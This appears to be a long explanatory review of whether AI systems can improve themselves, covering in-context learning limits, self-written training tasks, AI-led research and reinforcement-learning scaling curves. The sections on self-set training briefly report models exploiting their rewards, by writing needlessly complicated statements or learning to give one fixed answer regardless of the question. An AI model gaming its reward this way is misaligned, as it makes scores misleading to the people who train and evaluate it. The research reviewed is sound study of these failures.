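Self-improvement is open-ended if the system produces its own gains and each gain makes further ones possible, so that progress doesn't level off at a limit set by the starting point. Developers can extend a model's abilities by building more environments and running more training, but this isn't open-ended self-improvement, because people have to supply each new stage. Gains that a system produces itself can also level off. If the first round of training adds 10 points to a model's ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points.

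Three different processes might become open-ended:

- learning in use, the continual learning that today's models lack;
- self-set training, in which a model writes its own practice tasks and then trains on them;
- AI-led research, in which models do the research that produces their successors.

### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

Steven Byrnes doubts that a language model with fixed parameters can learn in use, however long its context. His standard is demanding. He has in mind the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, changed over a million games against itself, or the way a person changes over twenty years in a profession. Such learners acquire new ways of understanding a subject as well as new facts, and they work out things that nobody has shown them. His argument runs as follows:

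1. Take a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from a random start, adjusting its parameters as it plays.
2. Train a transformer to predict the program's moves over a million steps of this learning. Then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play on.
3. The transformer may copy play of the standard it has seen. To keep improving as the program would, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of further parameter changes, using only the activity inside a network whose own parameters no longer change.
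4. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would discover the learning program itself. A real transformer can only settle on whichever of its own possible computations comes closest.
5. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is therefore to carry them out, with code that changes parameters. A system that does this is no longer just imitating a learner.

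Byrnes also makes the stronger claim that no form of training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, can give a frozen model this ability. He argues that the difficulty comes from the frozen parameters, however the model acquired them. He accepts that a model can mimic a few parameter updates within its context, and might therefore match what a group of human experts achieves in a minute, but he doesn't think it could match what they achieve in a century. He doesn't conclude from this that language models can never lead to superintelligence.

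Critics reply that a model doesn't have to learn within a single pass, because it can write notes to itself. A note about where to look when a certain fault recurs will change what the model does later. The theorems on reasoning traces support this in principle, since a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any procedure, including a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts the theoretical point but considers it irrelevant in practice.

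To show why, he imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who understands matrices, and the model has to work out its meaning again in every pass, within a fixed number of layers. Its own notes don't solve the problem, because it has to read them the same way. A person would find the books just as baffling at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks the sentence would be easy.

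The critics think reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can easily use, and to try another when one fails. A transformer also stores internal results for each token, and later passes can use them, so a good explanation of matrices might work much like a change in the parameters. Byrnes answers that each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out, so an idea formed in the top layers can reach the bottom layers of the next pass only through the token the model writes.

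Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the answer probably depends on how deep the new subject is. Suppose each new concept rests on three simpler ones, and the hierarchy has ten levels. To unpack a top-level concept completely, a reader must go through $3^{10}$, or 59,049, basic ideas, while a reader who has mastered the level below needs only three. A long trace can do the unpacking, but a model that had to repeat it for every sentence would soon run out of tokens. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for a deep new science and weaker for work that adds a few ideas to familiar ones. Some of his critics think AI research is mostly work of this shallower kind, because models have already learned its statistics and programming in pretraining.

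The experiments so far do little to settle the matter. Researchers have trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learning programs, and report that they then improve within their context. Byrnes objects that in the papers he examined, no transformer clearly beat the best play in its training histories. One critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a learner choosing between slot machines for 50 turns, and the network kept learning until turn 100. This is a counterexample to any blanket claim that an imitator can't keep learning past the length of its training examples, but the learner only had to track how well each machine had paid.

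### Chess within a context

Chess is a good test because knowing the rules isn't enough to play it well. Suppose a model were trained without any chess, then given the rules and a large collection of games in its context. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, thinks the model could learn the rules this way but could not reach the level of the best human players. He also sees no sign in the leading models of late 2025 that larger pretraining runs will change this. His view is an informed judgement, since no experiment has tested a model of that size with chess left out of its training.

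The hard part is turning a record of games into an ability to judge a position at a glance. The length of the record is not an obvious obstacle. If a strong player has studied 20,000 games of 80 moves each, the record comes to about 5 million tokens at three tokens per move, which a model with a long enough context could hold.

Calculation can partly replace that judgement, but it requires examining a great many positions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Even a search that skips every line it can safely ignore has to examine about 86,000 positions to look three moves ahead for each side. At 50 tokens per position, the model would write more than 4 million tokens before making one move, and it would still have to evaluate the positions at the end of each line.

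A model with tools could write a chess program and let it play. The program would win games, but it would rely on already published search methods. The model could also write code that trains a new network by self-play. The system as a whole would then learn chess, but by changing parameters, as Byrnes says it must.

One objection is that chess takes far more practice than most tasks, so failure at chess would be little evidence of failure at ordinary work. Nesov is more concerned about research projects, where people have to become fluent in a theory they are still developing, or pick up skills they cannot usefully write down. A model that cannot do this within its context may complete each week's tasks well without getting better at the job.

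### Getting what a model learns into its parameters

Many developers are betting that these limits won't matter, according to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They expect training on millions of checkable tasks to make models so good at learning within a session that nobody will need to update the parameters afterwards. An employee may need six months of experience to become useful, but a model might fit the equivalent experience into its context.

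Patel doubts this, partly because of storage. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of internal results for every token in its context. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's parameters. Newer designs reduce the amount, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. He also argues that people learn by compressing experience into general knowledge, and that a growing store of exact records doesn't do this.

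Updating the parameters brings a different problem, because training needs far more examples than one user provides. Patel gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose code-completion model does learn from use, but learns the same thing from more than 400 million requests a day. No single company generates that much data about how it works.

New training can also damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. The overview *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, without returning to earlier sets. Supervised fine-tuning left the model with an average accuracy of 54% across all seven, while reinforcement learning did about as well as training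 on all the sets together. One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards text it would not have written. The result makes reinforcement learning a plausible way to update a model already in use, although every task in the experiment came with ready-made questions and a way to check the answers.

Patel suggests two ways to manage with less data. One is self-distillation, which would train the original model to make the predictions it makes after a long session, with the whole session in its context. This needs no checker, but the poor results of self-distillation in mathematics are a reason for caution. The other, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, is for the model to build simulations of its work and practise in them. As a precedent he cites EfficientZero, which played dozens of simulated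 steps for every step in the real game and could probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play, though a company is much harder to simulate.

### A model that sets up its own training

Nesov thinks language models acquire deep skills only through RLVR, which currently depends on people to choose each skill and build the tasks. He suggests that if a model could notice that it lacked a skill, write suitable tasks and checks, and train on them, it would have a workable substitute for continual learning. It would still need far more practice than a person, but what it learned would last.

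He estimates that the computing power for this already exists. A data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about 12 billion dollars a year, or 3 billion for three months. At 10 dollars per million tokens, that buys 300 trillion tokens. A task uses about 300,000 tokens if the model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, so the data centre could train a model on about a billion tasks. Having people build that many would cost between 200 billion and 2 trillion dollars at the prices Barber and Denain reported, so models would have to write them.

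Nesov expects automation to come first inside AI companies, while they train the next version of a model. Doing the same for each customer after release would be much harder. The early form would therefore teach new skills to successive models rather than to one model as it works. It also wouldn't improve the learning algorithm, so it could make models superhuman at many tasks and still leave them slow learners.

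Researchers have automated one part of the process, the selection of training data. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) introduces an agent that selects the most relevant data for a target task and then continues its own reinforcement learning on that data. Other systems go further and write the training tasks.

### Tasks that the model writes for itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs each proposed program twice and discards it if it fails or gives different results. It also checks the solutions by running code. The researchers supplied one starting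 example, a program that returns its input.

If the solver succeeds at a proposed task with frequency $s$, the proposer's reward is

$$R_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it completes seven times, and zero for one that it never completes. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for tasks that the solver can complete, but only rarely.

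With this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics, which it had not practised. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. The average gain rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to stop improving, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

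These gains are weaker evidence of self-improvement than they appear. As in other experiments with Qwen models, the large gain in mathematics may come mostly from eliciting abilities the model already had. Training the model to set tasks also added little. A general 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8% before training, 45.4% when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and 46.8% when they also trained the proposer.

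Later systems follow the same plan in other subjects. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several, including R-Zero, Agent0 and SPICE. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to formal proofs.

| System | What the model writes | What decides whether a solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Short Python programs and inputs | Running the program |
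| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | The most common of the model's own answers |
| Agent0 | Tasks that require tools | The most common of the model's own answers |
| SPICE | Questions based on documents | Reference answers based on the documents |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Mathematical statements in the formal language Lean | The Lean proof checker |

Software is another source of tasks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers SSR, a system in which one model alternates between inserting bugs into a program and fixing them.

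### Where the gains stop

R-Zero shows how a system without an outside check can train on its own errors. It rewards a question most when half of the solver's answers agree, which favours questions on which a majority vote is unreliable. If five answers out of ten give the same wrong number, the question earns the full reward and the solver then trains on that number as if it were correct.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at round 4 and began to fall at round 9. To see whether later rounds contained anything new, the researchers fitted a small language model to the questions and answers of each round and measured how well it predicted those of the next. If $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average negative log-probability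 per token under the small model fitted to $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$, the information gain is

$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1}).$$

A value near zero means the new text is as predictable as the old. The measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and the researchers found the same pattern in five other methods. They use the measure to give more weight to unfamiliar material and to stop training before accuracy declines. But it detects only novelty, and nonsense would also be hard to predict. Stopping early prevents the decline but does not make further progress possible.

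Self-written tasks may also be less varied than they look. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that systems like R-Zero compare questions only within the current batch, so they return to old types in later rounds. They also compare questions by wording, so they treat questions that test the same skill in different words as distinct. In *Tool-R0* (2026), smaller models practising with software tools usually peaked around the third round. A model with 3 billion parameters was still improving after five rounds, which suggests that larger models plateau later but doesn't show that they avoid a plateau.

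A dependable check on answers may not be enough by itself. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied models that predict what a program will print, and found that training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the reward, if nothing controlled which tasks entered the training set. When the solver's reward did not depend on the true answers, giving the task writer access to them sped up the collapse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) collects reports of other damage, including models that learned to ignore the question and give one fixed answer. A rising score on the target task can hide such damage to other abilities.

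### A longer run with a proof checker

Bailey and colleagues think earlier systems stalled because the task writer learned to exploit its reward. A statement can be difficult because it is pointlessly complicated, and practising on such statements teaches the solver little. In their system, the task writer starts from a theorem the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the new statement for relevance and clarity. The task writer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward similar to the one in *Absolute Zero*.

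The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 3,323 theorems, with eight attempts at each in every round. Without the guide, more than 80% of the new statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", a sign of needless complexity. With the guide, the share stayed close to that in the original theorems. In fewer than 80 rounds, the full system passed the level where the researchers estimated ordinary reinforcement learning would stop improving. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in four attempts at each.

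This last comparison is less striking given the number of attempts. The small model had produced 6.3 million outputs during training, while four attempts at each theorem come to about 13,000. The last 300 theorems that the system solved are more informative. As it came closer to proving each one, a growing share of the related statements became suitable for practice. Here a model was creating its own series of partial successes leading towards problems it could not yet solve, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs people to provide one.

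However, the system still depended on people to choose the theorems, and the researchers repeatedly read the generated statements and revised the guide's instructions to penalise faults they found. The experiment also does not show open-ended improvement. The researchers estimated that the full system would level off about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, using a curve that assumes a ceiling.

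In theory, a prover and a conjecturer working together can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Chen and Li (2026) prove this in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, where they represent theorems as points in a network and the conjecturer moves between neighbouring theorems. The result requires the network to be well connected and depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do. The number of theorems could also grow without mathematics advancing, since most true statements are of no interest. Chen and Li propose a diversity measure to steer the conjecturer away from artificial theorems.

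Byrnes accepts that self-distillation technically counts as continual learning, because code keeps changing the parameters. But he predicts that no closed system of language models will invent useful new concepts and train itself to use them. He regards proof checkers as important outside help, since people developed mathematics for centuries without one. The experiments so far are consistent with his prediction, but they use small models and measure how many problems the models solve, so they would be unlikely to detect a new concept. Outside formal subjects, self-training is also limited by the weaknesses of model judges. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between copies of a model drift into the same few patterns whatever the topic, which would make it hard for them to keep producing new ideas.

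### Models that do AI research

AI-led research avoids some of these difficulties because each generation of models can pass on its gains through the design and training of the next, so no single model has to learn while it works. Most of the evidence comes from companies measuring themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even at face value, the figure implies a modest acceleration. If it measured the share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Models would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace. This calculation leaves out any gain from models doing more experiments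 than people would have attempted, and any time lost to checking their work.

OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

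Outsiders have tested whether agents can do the less well-defined parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with a different company's model had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better, but the result fits the companies' own accounts, in which people choose and define the research and models carry it out.

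### Vindication or replacement

If models trained on reasoning traces eventually did all of this research and produced AGI, whether this vindicated the training method would depend on what they discovered. They might write better environments, clean up pretraining data and make reinforcement learning more efficient, until a model trained in essentially today's way qualified as AGI. The defenders of scaling would then be right about the method. But if the models invented a learning algorithm that let a system master a new job from a few weeks' experience, the sceptics would be right that reasoning-trace training lacked something needed for AGI, even though it had produced the models that found the missing part.

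Patel doubts that the second route would work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But designers don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, just as people who cannot fly can design aircraft. His objection holds only if finding the algorithm requires the kind of learning that the models lack, for instance because the search depends on new concepts that take months to absorb. If it only requires thousands of careful experiments on a known idea, models with good notes and plenty of computation might be enough.

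The two outcomes could also be hard to tell apart. A future system might update its parameters after every week of work, using outcome rewards for some skills and self-distillation for others. The most useful experiment would remove the new learning rule and keep everything else the same. If the system could still learn unfamiliar jobs, that ability would come mainly from reasoning-trace training. If it couldn't, reasoning-trace training would have served mainly to find the new rule.

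## The case that scaling is enough, and the measured returns

Defenders of scaling expect more reasoning-trace training, applied to more kinds of task and better base models, to produce AGI without a replacement method. Their case depends partly on how much each increase in training improves a model, which researchers and at least one large developer have measured since late 2025.

### Amodei's argument

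Dario Amodei set out a recent version of the case in February 2026, in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. It rests on four premises:

1. Only a few inputs matter, and clever new methods add little to them.
2. Results improve in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, on many kinds of task.
3. Training on a broad enough range of tasks produces general ability.
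4. Models need far more data than people do, but this probably doesn't matter, because a trained model learns well from what is in its context.

The first premise goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document Amodei wrote in 2017. He remembers listing seven inputs. Five were the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep improving the model as training grows. The other two concerned numerical stability, which keeps large training runs from going wrong. He considers text prediction a suitable objective, and reinforcement learning too, even with a subjective reward.

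The second premise says that accuracy $R$ depends on training compute $C$ roughly as

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_0),$$

where $R_0$ is the accuracy at some starting amount $C_0$. Each tenfold increase in training then adds the same number of points, $b$. Amodei says that other companies have published such results for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures for Anthropic's models.

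Amodei supports the third premise by analogy with OpenAI's early language models. As he recalls, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern without having been trained to do so. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is changing in the same way as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers aren't trying to cover every skill with RL environments, just as they weren't trying to cover every sentence with web pages.

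The analogy shows how breadth could help, but the web already contained text on almost every subject, whereas somebody has to build each RL environment. It is also unclear how many kinds of task would match the web's breadth. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. The extra problems improved programming but did not help everywhere. After the mathematics training, the scores of the Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models also moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. These results suggest that breadth does not help automatically, but they are weak evidence against Amodei, since adding a second genre of fiction to GPT-1's training would probably not have produced GPT-2 either.

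Amodei puts the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Apart from disruptions such as a war over Taiwan, his main doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says training on verifiable tasks already carries over substantially to such work. If he is wrong, he expects models to master everything verifiable and only part of the rest, which is close to what Ruthenis predicted.

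### The bitter lesson

Amodei compares his hypothesis to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that general methods that can use more computation keep overtaking those programs. His examples include chess and Go.

The essay recommends methods that keep improving with more computation, but a reader can accept that advice and still doubt that a particular method is one of them. Sutton himself is sceptical of language models. Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, paraphrased the objection for Amodei, warning that it might not be exactly Sutton's view. The objection, which resembles Patel's own argument about RL environments, is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need such environments to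 learn Excel or a web browser, so developers are scaling the wrong thing.

The bitter lesson can even count against RL environments, since the experts who write them put a lot of human knowledge into the training, as in Millidge's comparison with expert systems. Unlike the builders of expert systems, these experts specify what counts as success and leave the model to find out how to achieve it. Whether that difference is large enough to answer the objection depends on Amodei's third premise.

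### What "scaling alone" could mean

In the narrowest sense, the claim that scaling alone is enough means that a developer could succeed by training the same model for longer, on the same problems, with the same algorithm. Amodei doesn't claim this. His list of inputs includes the quantity and breadth of data, and his version lets developers add environments and improve the base model. Someone could also count better algorithms as scaling, but then almost any success would confirm the claim.

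Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, raised this problem in Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that if someone found a whole new way of training models, it would be ambiguous whether that was scaling or "just using your resources".

The human labour that goes into building RL tasks is also easy to overlook. People wrote the web's text for their own reasons, so developers got that work almost free for pretraining. At the higher prices that Barber and Denain reported, building an RL task costs nearly as much as training on it. A developer who wanted ten times as much training on new tasks would therefore have to spend nearly ten times as much on building them, unless models did more of the building.

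Most published measurements test scaling in the narrow sense, because they hold the model and the problems fixed. Disappointing results would not refute Amodei, but they would show how much the other inputs must contribute.

### Ord's comparison of training and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord agrees that results have improved with the logarithm of training compute, but argues that the rate of improvement is poor. His main evidence is the pair of charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute, each covering about a hundredfold increase. A later chart, based on another version of the AIME competition, covers a thousandfold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3.

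| What increases | Size of the increase | AIME accuracy, as Ord reads the charts | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Training compute, o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Training compute, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

In Ord's rounded figures, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much training compute. That is a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 15 per tenfold increase in training compute.

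At 15 points per tenfold increase in training, each extra point requires increasing total training by 17%. Because that total keeps growing, one more point after a ten-thousandfold increase takes 10,000 times as much additional training as the first point did.

The inference slope has fairly wide support. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, though he notes that some models level off earlier. The training slope is based on one company's charts for one competition. Ord also notes that o3 matches o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, which fits his rule if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weak support because OpenAI has not said how much more training GPT-5 received.

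### Why the early gains were cheap

A gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute was worthwhile when reinforcement learning was only a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ord argues that the same tenfold increase requires far more additional compute once reinforcement learning uses as much as pretraining. The table extends his example, with pretraining compute held constant at 1.

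| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Under Ord's rule, each row would add about 15 points. Moving from the first row to the second raises the total by only 9%, while moving from the third to the fourth multiplies it by five and a half. xAI's July 2025 chart suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, and in November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it. He expected ten or a hundred times more reinforcement learning to bring perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer come with only a small increase in the total. Outsiders cannot easily check this forecast because developers keep the relevant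 figures confidential.

Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, its compute would have to grow a millionfold. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 processors with five data centres the size of the one that trained it, and using five years of the world's electricity.

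This last figure is much less reliable than the comparison it comes from. It is the product of two rough conversions, and one of the two earlier studies used board games. If a hundredfold increase in training were worth only a hundredfold increase in inference, the figure would fall from a million to 10,000.

### How much of the gain comes from longer traces

Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to their longer traces. He plotted Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the number of tokens it used, and added the earlier Claude model that he thinks Anthropic built it from. The earlier model fell slightly below the line. Ord attributes the gap at equal token counts to the direct effect of training, and the rest of the rise along the line to the use of more tokens at inference.

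| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest traces had about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's answers. A company pays for training once, but it pays for these tokens every time someone uses the model.

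It is less useful for deciding what training adds to a model's ability, because the shares credited to training and inference depend on which is counted first. Suppose the earlier model had also received 30 times as many tokens on MATH and had gained only 5 points from them. Counting inference first would then credit 5 of the 34 points to inference and 29 to training. Such a small gain is plausible, since GPT-4o barely improved when researchers took the most common of its 16 answers. Most of the benefit requires both the training and the tokens. Ord acknowledges this, saying that reinforcement learning let models use longer traces productively.

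### Objections to Ord's argument

Critics have built on this point, arguing that any given model can benefit from only so much extra inference, and that training raises that limit. Ord's exchange rate implies that Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning would match the finished model if it had about 100 times as much inference compute, but the critics doubt that it would. They expect the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning to help at least as much as the last, mostly by making even longer traces useful.

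Ord agrees that training and inference work together in this way, but argues that developers then have to pay for both, so reinforcement learning cannot prevent the cost per use from rising. His main claim is that growth in computation will contribute less to progress than it used to. He leaves open whether something else, such as automated research, will make up for it.

The critics reply that customers will pay more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks, and that a model can cost much more than today's and still be cheaper than a person. Ord finds this plausible for some industrial uses but not for ordinary consumers. Many consumers pay a little under $1 a day, and a thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to nearly $1,000 a day. He thinks typical consumers would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future.

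Another objection is that long traces from current models can become training data for later models, which may then reach the same answers in fewer tokens. If so, the need for long traces is partly temporary. Ord's comparison of published models cannot measure this effect, and its results may also partly reflect changes in pretraining.

Ord had also linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each reward. One critic pointed out a mathematical gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart, but its slope would stay the same. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training.

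Ord accepted the point and suggested that lengthening traces could be part of the reason. In DeepSeek's training, the length of a trace grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If $n$ is the number of steps and each step costs an amount proportional to $n$, then the total compute $C$ is proportional to $n^2$, and

$$\log n = \tfrac12 \log C + \text{constant}.$$

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the growing trace length alone halves the accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in compute.

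This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is for developers to limit the length of traces. The critic guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning (the 1.5th or 2nd power), whereas Ord's estimate implies a millionfold increase (the 3rd power). The critic's figures are guesses too, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the slope.

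### Curves with a ceiling

In the February interview, Patel told Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. In fact, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had proposed one four months earlier, for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

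Here $R_C$ is the average success rate after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The middle of such a curve is almost straight. For example, a model might start at 20% accuracy, with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour) and $B = 1$. The table compares this model's accuracy with a straight line that meets the curve at 3,160 and 31,600 GPU-hours.

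| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3,160 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 5,620 | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 17,800 | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| 31,600 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 100,000 | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 79.4% | 112.3% |

Over the tenfold range from 3,160 to 31,600 hours, the straight line and the S-curve never differ by more than about 0.6 points, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. At 100,000 hours the line is nearly 7 points too high, and at a million it predicts an impossible score. A developer who has seen only the middle of the curve cannot tell from the fit whether scores will level off. Ord presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the central part of a larger S-curve.

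Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test the formula, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it with repeated passes through about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. This is good evidence that developers can forecast a stable run over a doubling of compute, but Amodei's hypothesis concerns much larger increases.

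They also changed one part of the training method at a time to see what moved the ceiling.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on the speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Beat the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning |
| Longer traces (about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
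| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 52% to 61% in the early tests | Little effect in the final method |
| Different loss function | Much higher in the early tests, similar in the final method | Faster |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | About the same | Much faster |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | About the same | About the same |

The results for arithmetic and the loss function come from two rounds of experiments. In the first, the researchers added each change to a basic method, and several changes raised the ceiling. In the second, they combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points, so small differences in ceiling mean little.

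These findings partly support Amodei's first premise. The gain from more precise arithmetic fits his emphasis on numerical stability, and most of the clever choices mattered less once the whole method worked well. But the early tests show that a poor method can have a ceiling that more computation does not remove. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that leads at small scale can fall behind at large scale, so a developer might keep the wrong one for a long time.

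By Khatri and colleagues' formula, going from a tenth of the total gain to nine tenths takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute. ScaleRL's $B$ was about 2 in the second round of experiments, so the factor was about nine. Most of the improvement on this set of problems therefore came within a tenfold increase in compute, whereas on Ord's line OpenAI's models kept improving over four tenfold increases. The comparison is loose, because Khatri and colleagues left the earliest part of each run out of their fits and OpenAI has not said what else changed between o1 and o3. Still, it suggests that continuing progress needs new problems or better models as well as longer runs, which is scaling in Amodei's sense but not in the narrow one.

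### Newer curves

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has the clearest curve from a large developer that year. Meta reports that accuracy on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, whether measured on a single attempt or as at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The results support Amodei's second premise for a commercial model and extend beyond mathematics contests.

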